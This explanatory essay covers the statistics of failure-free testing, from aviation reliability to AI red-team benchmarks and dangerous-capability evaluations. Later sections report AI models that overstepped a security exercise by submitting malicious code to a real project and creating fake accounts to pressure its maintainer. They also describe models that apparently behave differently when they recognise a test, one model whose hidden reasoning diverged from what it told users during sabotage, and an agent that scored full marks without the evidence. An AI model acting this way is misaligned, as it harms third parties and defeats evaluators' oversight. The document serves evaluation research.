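Runs without a failure cannot verify that a system never fails, but they can refute the claim that it fails often, and a tester can calculate how many she needs. Suppose she wants to reject the claim "the failure rate is at least r" with a false rejection rate of at most a. If the rate is exactly r, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ, and at higher rates it is lower. She can therefore reject the claim after n runs without a failure if (1 − r)ⁿ ≤ a. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − r), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

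n ≥ ln(a) ÷ ln(1 − r).

| Rate to rule out | Runs without a failure, a = 5% | Runs without a failure, a = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 66 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |

Ruling out a lower failure rate adds more runs than increasing certainty does. Cutting *a* from 5% to 0.1% takes 2.3 times as many runs, while ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The 3,000 runs in the running example are five more than the minimum needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with *a* at 5%.

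The calculation assumes that the usual conditions for the binomial formula hold and that the scoring misses no failures. If an automated judge detects only half of the failures, the tester needs about twice as many runs to reach the same conclusion. If it never detects one kind of failure, no number of runs can rule that kind out.

### The rule of three

A tester who already has a result can solve the formula for the rate instead. After n runs without a failure, she can reject every rate above 1 − a^(1/n). For a = 5%, ln(a) is close to −3, and for small rates ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

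The rule became known through medicine. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or complications, but after 50 operations without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 6%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 patients. With 30 patients it gives a limit of 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%, but with 10 it gives 30% instead of 26%.

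Treating the upper limit as an estimate of the rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an established operation kills 2 patients in 100, and a new one has killed none of its first 100. A surgeon who takes the upper limit of 3% as the new operation's death rate will stay with the old one. But the new operation's expected death rate is only about 1% with a flat prior, and 0.5% with another common "uninformative" prior, Beta(½, ½). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire in later calculations and that uninformative priors can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends putting everything one knows into the prior and using the whole posterior distribution.

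### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers argued about the limits of failure-free testing long before language models existed. In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours to support the claim that a function meets this limit.

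In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for one to fail.

Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing finds the faults that cause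 the most failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Testers could calculate this from the measured failure rate of each version. But versions written by different programmers tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. To show that coincident failures are rare enough, engineers would need as much testing as for the original claim.

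Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is 50%. The same holds for a system that completes 3,000 runs without failing, if the assessor starts with a flat prior. An assessor can therefore give even odds to a billion failure-free hours only after seeing a billion already, or with strong grounds for confidence before the test. A developer's record provides some grounds, but not strong ones. If ten out of ten earlier products met the requirement, an assessor who started with no opinion should give the next one a probability of 11/12, or 92%, of meeting it.

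According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The limit on what testing can show depends on how much testing people can do, and faster computers have moved it. Writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, but in 2011 the two denied having proposed one. As simulated tests grow longer, doubts about the test equipment and the scoring matter more than the number of runs.

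This applies well to language models because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a run costs one cent, a test that rules out a failure rate of 1 in a million costs $30,000, and one for 1 in a billion costs $30 million. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can replace a million years of operation. An agent is more like the aircraft if it works for a day on each task and an expert has to check its work.

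Levy and Perl propose to get more information from each run by recording how close the system came to failing. They test classifiers, such as one that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. Their method changes an input slightly at random many times and records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the tester can calculate how often they would cross the failure threshold, even if none did. For example, if the threshold lies five standard deviations above the average score, the failure probability is about 3 in 10 million, and a thousand samples are enough to estimate it.

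The method lacks data on rare events, so it relies on an assumption about them. Suppose the scores are normally distributed except on 1 input in 10,000, where the classifier fails badly. A sample of 1,000 inputs would include none of these about 90% of the time, and the scores would then pass a check for normality even though the true failure rate was hundreds of times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, and mention language models whose prompts contain random typos.

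### What 520 harmless answers are worth

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, a tester can conclude that its failure rate on such requests is below 1 in 174. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should move someone's beliefs. Kaur compares a failure rate p with half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. After n independent runs without a failure, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is

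((1 − p/2) ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ,

or roughly e^(np/2) when p is small. If one of the runs fails, the ratio is about half as large. The table shows both cases for 520 runs.

| Rates compared | After 0 failures | After 1 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 13.7 to 1 for the lower | 6.8 to 1 for the lower |
| 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 to 1 for the lower | 1.2 to 1 for the higher |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower | 1.5 to 1 for the higher |
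| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the lower | 1.9 to 1 for the higher |

When a behaviour is rare, a test with no failures hardly changes the odds between Kaur's two rates, because neither rate was likely to produce a failure. Even when the alternative is a system that never fails, the evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000 is only 1.7 to 1, so the small change is not due to Kaur choosing two similar rates.

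A test with one failure is as informative as a test with none when p is about ln(2) ÷ n, which is 1 in 750 for 520 runs. Below that rate, one failure is more informative, and its likelihood ratio approaches 2 to 1 as p falls, regardless of the number of prompts.

Kaur also says that above this rate a zero-failure result outweighs a single failure, and that at a rate of 1 in 100 it provides 1.4 times as much evidence. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misread. When the higher rate is above about 1 in 375, it predicts enough failures that seeing only one in 520 runs also favours the lower rate. At 1 in 100, both results are therefore reassuring, and 0 failures is more reassuring than 1. The two results favour different rates, with zero failures being the stronger evidence, only between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

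To double the odds in favour of the lower rate, a tester needs about 1.39 ÷ p runs without a failure. If testers can do at most 100,000 runs, no benchmark can do this for rates below about 1 in 72,000. In such cases, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to rely on other kinds of evidence, but does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures. The limit depends on the assumed maximum number of runs. With 10 million runs it would be 1 in 7.2 million, which supports Littlewood and Strigini's view that there is no fixed limit.

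Doubling the odds is also a low standard. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. She needs a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 to release the model. That takes 915 runs without a failure if the higher rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Kaur wrote partly in reply to critics who regard safety benchmarks as close to worthless, and the reply is convincing for common failures. A model that fails 1 time in 100 would complete 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time. Testing for that failure rate at the 5% level requires 299 prompts, and seven of the eight evaluation suites Kaur reviewed have that many. For a failure rate of 8%, 36 prompts are enough. But a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would complete all 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time. With the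 2,100 questions in SafetyBench, the largest suite, that figure would fall to 12%, but these are multiple-choice questions about safety and are not designed to elicit harmful answers.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. If a developer halves a failure rate of 1 in 100, a comparison on AdvBench detects the improvement only 23% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

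All these figures are based on treating the prompts as independent draws, but benchmarks often contain many variations of a few requests. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations per request and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. If the variations always succeeded or failed together, the 520 prompts would be equivalent to only 52, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%. The correction is approximate, and a tester who sees no failures cannot estimate the correlation from those results, so she needs to estimate it from other tests.

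### When a determined search finds nothing

A failure by skilled attackers, who adapt their prompts to the model's responses, to obtain a harmful answer may be much more informative than the same result from a fixed list of prompts. Kaur extends the calculation to such adaptive campaigns. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign obtains a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it obtains one from an acceptable model. If the campaign obtains no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio in favour of the acceptable model is (1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁).

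In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one (0.9 ÷ 0.1). A fixed benchmark that compares failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reach the same 9 to 1 ratio. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign gives a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, and five give 7.6 to 1. If it succeeds equally often against both, an unsuccessful campaign provides no evidence about whether the model is safe, even if the success rate is 90%.

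This is why Kaur considers attack success rates a poor measure of how good a test is. Developers usually report how often an attack works on unsafe models, but what matters is how well it separates them from acceptable ones. (Kaur exaggerates slightly in saying that two campaigns with the same success rate differ in evidence by two orders of magnitude. On the logarithmic scale Kaur uses, the figures for five campaigns of each kind are 15.85 and 2.92 bits, a factor of about five.)

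Each trial in the calculation is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has completed one trial. For a second trial, another expert has to start afresh without knowing what the first one tried. Counting each message as a trial would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous capability. If a team of attackers obtains harmful answers from the control in 9 of 10 campaigns, its failure to obtain them from a new model is some evidence that the new model lacks the capability. Without a control, testers can't tell how much evidence such a failure provides. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Even a good control can mislead if the new model recognises the test and behaves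 differently. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

Developers and regulators sometimes want to conclude that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task. Tests for this count each success at the task as a failure of the system. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the question as a one-sided test with the null hypothesis that the success rate is at least p₀. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the capability is absent.

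Evaluators readily show that a model can do something, but Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that evaluators rarely give rigorous evidence that a model cannot do something at a rate that matters for policy. They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were too small for the thresholds their policy claims imply. Under the zero-failure bound, 10 attempts without a success rule out only success rates above 26%, and 50 rule out only those above 6%.

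A plan that allows no successes needs the fewest runs, but it often fails to clear models whose true rate is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the model's true rate is 1 in 10,000. A plan of 2,995 runs with no successes allowed clears this model in 74% of tests. If the evaluator instead plans 4,742 runs and allows one success, she clears it in 92% of tests, and the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold is still 5%. She has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a test of 2,995 runs after seeing a success would raise that chance above 5%.

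Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every run and stops when it becomes high or low enough. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent. No method can need fewer runs than the 2,995 required by the zero-failure bound, because any rule that clears a model after fewer runs without a success would wrongly clear more than 5% of models at the threshold. But an evaluator who would otherwise plan 4,742 runs can save more than a third of them if she is allowed to stop soon after the 2,995th.

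Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive the Bonferroni correction and the less strict Simes correction for evaluations of several capabilities. An evaluator needs the Bonferroni correction if she wants to publish a separate conclusion about every capability. With 20 capabilities and a threshold of 1 in 100, it raises the number of runs without a success required for each capability from 299 to 597. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns experiments on how much AI helps people to do harm, recommends lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real dangers. It also recommends reporting the uncorrected p-values.

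Such experiments compare people with and without access to a model, and a finding of "no significant difference" corresponds to a test with no failures. That finding means little if the study had low power, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers name the smallest increase in harmful ability that would be a concern and recruit enough participants to detect it 95% of the time. If they find no significant difference, they should use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data reject the hypothesis that the effect lies outside limits set in advance.

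Even a large test in which the model never succeeds at a task covers only the elicitation methods that the evaluators used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do. Further training, better tools or new prompting methods may later enable the same model to do tasks it once failed. The paper adds that the problem is more manageable for misuse, where evaluators need to consider only what people can get the model to do, than for a system that might act on its own.

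### One attempt and many

A limit on the failure rate per attempt can also mislead, because attackers and agents can try again. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be just under 1 in 1,000 runs. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts produce at least one failure 63% of the time. To show that the risk over 1,000 attempts is at most 1%, a tester would need about 298,000 runs without a failure.

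The calculation changes when a task has several steps. Phuong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could carry out long, dangerous tasks by dividing each task into milestones and starting the model from a prepared state before each one. In a task with four milestones, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these results, they calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability that a single complete trial succeeds. They did not say how likely the model is to succeed if it tries repeatedly.

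In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask how many attempts an agent can make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone. They show that the answer depends on what a failed attempt erases. If the agent has the same probability p of passing each of the four milestones, all 40 test runs fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so the test cannot rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone.

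Suppose first that any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then has to pass four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. In B attempts, such a sequence can begin in at most B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) ÷ 16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (With a computer-assisted proof, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raise the figure to 185.)

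Now suppose that the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so it needs only four successes in total, in any of its attempts. If its success rate is 8.8%, its chance of completing the task is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same test results support only 10 attempts. In 169 attempts, the chance is more than 99.9%.

Many tasks lie between these extremes. An agent that has found a password or rented a server will often keep it when a later step fails, but may have to repeat other work. A developer who reports only the rate per attempt leaves out how much progress the agent keeps after a failure, which determines whether 169 attempts are safe or disastrous.

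The difference grows with the number of attempts. For a task with four milestones, a million attempts and a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that testers need about 1,200 failed test runs if the agent always has to start again, and about 16 million if it keeps all its progress. When progress is saved only at certain checkpoints, they find that testers should concentrate on the stretches the agent is unlikely to complete within its budget and divide their runs equally among the milestones in them, since runs on stretches it would almost certainly complete are nearly useless.

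These guarantees assume that the agent cannot bypass the milestones, and that its chance of passing each one is never higher in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The second assumption can be false if the agent learns from its failures, if the states it reaches by itself are easier than the ones the testers prepared, or if its successes share a cause. Suppose that 5% of users give the agent an instruction with which it always succeeds, and that it never succeeds for the others. A tester who starts every run with a new user measures a success rate of 5% at each of two milestones and, if she multiplies the rates, expects the agent to pass both in a row 0.25% of the time. In use, the same user is present at both milestones, so the agent passes both 5% of the time.

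## Assumptions between a test and a claim about deployment

A tester expected an agent to pass two milestones in a row 0.25% of the time, but it did so 5% of the time. She had measured both success rates correctly but wrongly assumed that the successes had no common cause. Every test depends on auxiliary assumptions like this one, which are the conditions besides the claim itself that must hold for the result to bear on the claim.

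The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a hypothesis in physics yields predictions only in combination with other theories, including theories about the instruments. A failed prediction therefore shows that something in the combination is false, but not which part. W. V. Quine extended the argument to all empirical knowledge in 1951, and philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem. If a system fails at most 1 time in 1,000, as claimed, and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the probability of 8 or more failures in 3,000 runs is at most 1.2%. A tester who sees 8 failures can reject the combination of the claim and the assumptions, but the developer can keep the claim by denying an assumption. A false assumption may also be the only reason a test shows no failures.

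| Assumption | How a good system could look bad if it is false | How a bad system could look good if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The runs are independent | One overloaded server causes a burst of failures | The runs reuse a few prompts that happen to be harmless |
| The sampling frame represents deployment | Testers use harder prompts than the public does | Testers leave out the requests that cause failures |
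| The scorer is correct | It flags harmless responses | It misses failures |
| The elicitation is sufficient, but realistic | Testers try harder than any user would | Testers miss a technique that users later find |
| The system does not change | The developer fixes a fault after the test | The operator adds new tools after the test |
| Behaviour does not depend on being tested | A model does things in a supposed simulation that it would not do elsewhere | A model avoids things in a supposed test that it would do elsewhere |

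Some of these are more doubtful than others in a given test. Suppose the tester is 80% sure of the claim and 90% sure that her automated scorer works. For simplicity, the true failure rate is either 1 or 3 in 1,000, and a broken scorer adds 2 false alarms per 1,000 runs. After 8 reported failures, Bayes's theorem lowers her confidence in the claim to 40% and her confidence in the scorer to 73%. If she had started out 90% sure of the claim and 80% sure of the scorer, she would end up 73% sure of the claim and 40% sure of the scorer. In both cases, her confidence falls more in whichever she trusted less beforehand. She can do better by reading the eight responses, which tests the scorer without assuming anything about the claim.

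### Many runs on few prompts

Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 prompts, each run 30 times. Kaur's correction for benchmarks with many variations of one request also works for repeated runs of one prompt. Statisticians call its divisor the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is now the number of runs per prompt and ρ the correlation between them. The formula comes from adding up variances. If each run has variance σ², it also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 other runs on its prompt, so the variance of the total is D times what it would be for independent runs. Dividing the number of runs by D gives the effective sample size.

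The correlation is the share of the variance between prompts. It is 0 in an even system, which fails equally often on every prompt, and 1 in a concentrated one, which always fails on some prompts and never fails on the others. The last column of the table gives the zero-failure bound calculated from the effective sample size.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper limit after 0 failures |
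|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 15 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 30 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the limit four times as high. Repeating the same prompts more often hardly helps, because with 100 prompts at that correlation the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, give an extreme example. They simulated 3,456,000 episodes of a decision-making system to see how well an evaluator could detect faults planted in its components. To bound the rate of false alarms, they counted each of the 20 components they could evaluate as one independent case. The evaluator raised no false alarms, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting each component separately at each level of demand would have given 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but many of those cases involve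 the same component.

### What a scorer's errors do to a rate

Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the scorer flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The expected rate of flagged responses is

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose a system fails exactly 1 time in 1,000, and the scorer catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless responses. Then q, the rate of flagged responses, is 2.9 in 1,000, nearly three times the true failure rate. In 3,000 runs, the tester can expect about 9 flagged responses, 6 of them false alarms. She will see 8 or more in 64% of tests, compared with 1.2% with a perfect scorer.

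If she knows s and f, she can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

Eight flags in 3,000 runs then give an estimate of 0.7 in 1,000, which is within the limit. But if f is 0.1% rather than 0.2%, the estimate is 1.9 in 1,000, and if f is 0.3%, it is negative. The tester can't easily measure f precisely enough to settle this. If the scorer flags 2 of 1,000 responses that people have already judged harmless, f could plausibly be anything from 0.02% to 0.7%. For rare failures, it is therefore much better to check every flagged response by hand than to correct the rate with the formula. Checking the flags doesn't reveal the failures that the scorer missed, but the tester can estimate those by mixing known failures into the data and counting how many the scorer catches.

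A scorer can also apply its rule correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, studied benchmarks that ask AI agents to answer biological questions by analysing data. Agents using Anthropic's Claude models answered correctly 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without any. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the correct answer, a gene, from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway by eliminating the other options, and received full marks. When they edited the data to remove or reverse the evidence, only 41% of answers were correct on the original data and also responded to both edits. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes, as a general check, that a benchmark is invalid if a system without the claimed ability can pass it.

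Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is on tests of dangerous capabilities, so staff at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, read transcripts by hand before publishing such results. Reading only what a model tells its user would not be enough. In another AISI study, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage that it had already reasoned about, its internal reasoning did not match what it presented to the user in 65% of cases.

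### When a model may recognise the test

Measuring a scorer's errors is much easier than finding out whether a model would have behaved differently outside a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. Testers had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though nobody was harmed. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

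AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, which differs from ordinary use. The figure of 9 in 43 therefore does not estimate how often the public version would do this.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in other models. They built 100 simulated exercises and ran each model two to five times on each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not try.

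| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
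| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Several of the assumptions affect these figures. The runs are not independent. For Opus 5.5, the upper limit on the rate is 1% if repeated runs of an exercise are independent, but 3% if they always have the same result. The worst-case limit for GPT-5.5 is also 3%, despite its 200 extra runs, because it faced the same 100 exercises. Opus 5 simulated the environment and classified the results for every model, including itself, so its errors could affect every model's figure. Opus 4.8 reached its limit on text length before the end of 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, so its 0% may not hold where attacking is easier. Similarly, Anthropic says that differences between models in its own audits may partly arise because the auditors did not find the setup most likely to bring out a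 model's failures.

None of this could explain the drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the Anthropic models released after it. Järviniemi and colleagues consider two explanations. Newer models may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognising when their behaviour is being tested and avoid attacking in those cases. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, and identified the purpose of the exercise 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models did both much more often.

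If a newer model never attacked when it recognised a test, but otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to get the rate down to 0.3%. Recognition combined with a real fall in the tendency to attack is a more plausible explanation than recognition alone. A model that recognises 90% of tests and attacks in 3% of the others would also have a rate of 0.3%, but it would attack ten times as often outside tests. Testers can't easily tell these cases apart, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

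### What the replays add

The researchers also replayed the original incident. During long tasks, software replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications (for example, that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise), and let models continue in a simulated environment. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for 225 runs per model.

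With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. A lack of information alone does not explain this older model's high attack rate, so it had a fault that later training could correct. Better behaviour could explain the newer models' lower rates, but the replays do not show that training corrected the fault.

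Opus 5.5 did not attack in any replay, as expected under either explanation. After reading transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues thought its improvement might be partly due to recognizing the test, because it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test.

The replays of other models count against the idea that low rates in the 100 exercises show a general improvement. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attacked in those exercises, but all three often continued the attack in the replays, even in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the replays started in the middle of an attack and counted preparations as attacking. The replays also all started from the same incident, so the 225 runs are informative mainly about that one situation. Still, they show that 100 varied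 exercises can produce a rate near zero and miss a situation in which the behaviour is common.

Suspecting a simulation can also raise the measured attack rate, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more readily than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its attack rate of 32% is difficult to interpret. However, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even when it expressed substantial uncertainty about whether its targets were real.

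Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because in the original incident the model made the same claim when the person involved was real. It also gave poor reasons. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such files, so the file is weak evidence either way.

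Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret because it cannot, on its own, rule out that the system will act differently afterwards. Zhang and Li prove that two agents can produce identical records under the conditions a tester observed and still respond differently under others, so no score based on those records can distinguish them.

### Repairing a claim or rescuing it

Since a test can only refute a claim together with auxiliary assumptions, a developer can blame one of those assumptions after every bad result. Sometimes this is correct. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers blamed an unknown planet, calculated where it should be, and in 1846 found Neptune there. When Mercury also deviated from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the deviation.

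Popper accepted a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the theory as a whole more testable. He used the term "ad hoc" for changes that merely protect a theory from refutation. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought changes should be judged as a series instead of separately. In his terms, a research programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if its changes only accommodate known results.

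Suppose a developer responds to 8 failures in 3,000 runs by blaming the scorer. This is a repair if she predicts that human reviewers will clear most of the eight responses, and they do. If the reviewers confirm the failures and she then says that five of the prompts were not "normal use", she may be rescuing the claim. Removing only those five runs leaves 3 failures in about 3,000, which is consistent with the claim. But her definition of normal use must also apply to the prompts that caused no failure. If it excludes 2,500 of the 3,000 runs, 3 failures remain in 500 runs. A system at the limit would fail three or more times in 500 runs only 1.4% of the time, so the result still counts against the claim.

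The replays tested one such defence, that Mythos 5 does not knowingly attack real people and had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. If so, it should have stopped once it had enough information to identify the target as real when asked. It continued in every run with the 16 clarifications, so the defence failed.

Critics can rescue claims too. Someone who thinks Opus 5.5 is dangerous can say it got good results because it recognised the test. This is a reasonable hypothesis if the critic predicts, for example, that more realistic exercises will lead to more attacks. If the critic explains every good result this way, whatever the exercise was like, no result could count in the model's favour.

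### Making a rescue visible

A repair is easier to tell from a rescue if the developer lists the assumptions before the test. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They record each reason to doubt part of the argument, called a defeater, along with the part it affects and whether anyone has answered it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through the case of a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp starts from a published safety case by Google DeepMind, which argued that a model could not cause severe harm through scheming because it lacked the necessary abilities. The researchers list 18 defeaters, of which 17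 are still unresolved. Several concern the assumptions between a test and deployment:

- A model might recognise the test conditions and change its behaviour.
- Tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed agent abilities that the tested model lacked.
- The evidence that the model lacks stealth and the evidence that it lacks awareness of its situation come from the same kind of test, so one flaw could undermine both.
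- The company's target of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation and no statement of confidence.

DeepMind originally argued that a model is safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) had already objected that a model with stealth alone could still do severe harm, because the text it receives might contain the information it needs. The reviewers recommended requiring the model to lack both.

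Barrett and colleagues responded to the defeaters by changing the argument so that RobotCorp's case relies mainly on controls, such as monitoring the code, and less on the model's behaviour in tests. They rate recognition of tests as a severe problem for the argument from inability but inapplicable to the argument from controls. This is a repair in Popper's sense, because it adds claims about the controls that people can test and refute. Those claims have defeaters of their own, such as the possibility that the agent acts faster than people can respond. RobotCorp's decision therefore changes from deploying the agent to continuing to invest in the controls and the evidence. The case makes the assumption of an unchanged system explicit, because it covers three months and requires a new version of the model to be validated again before it may add code to the company's products.

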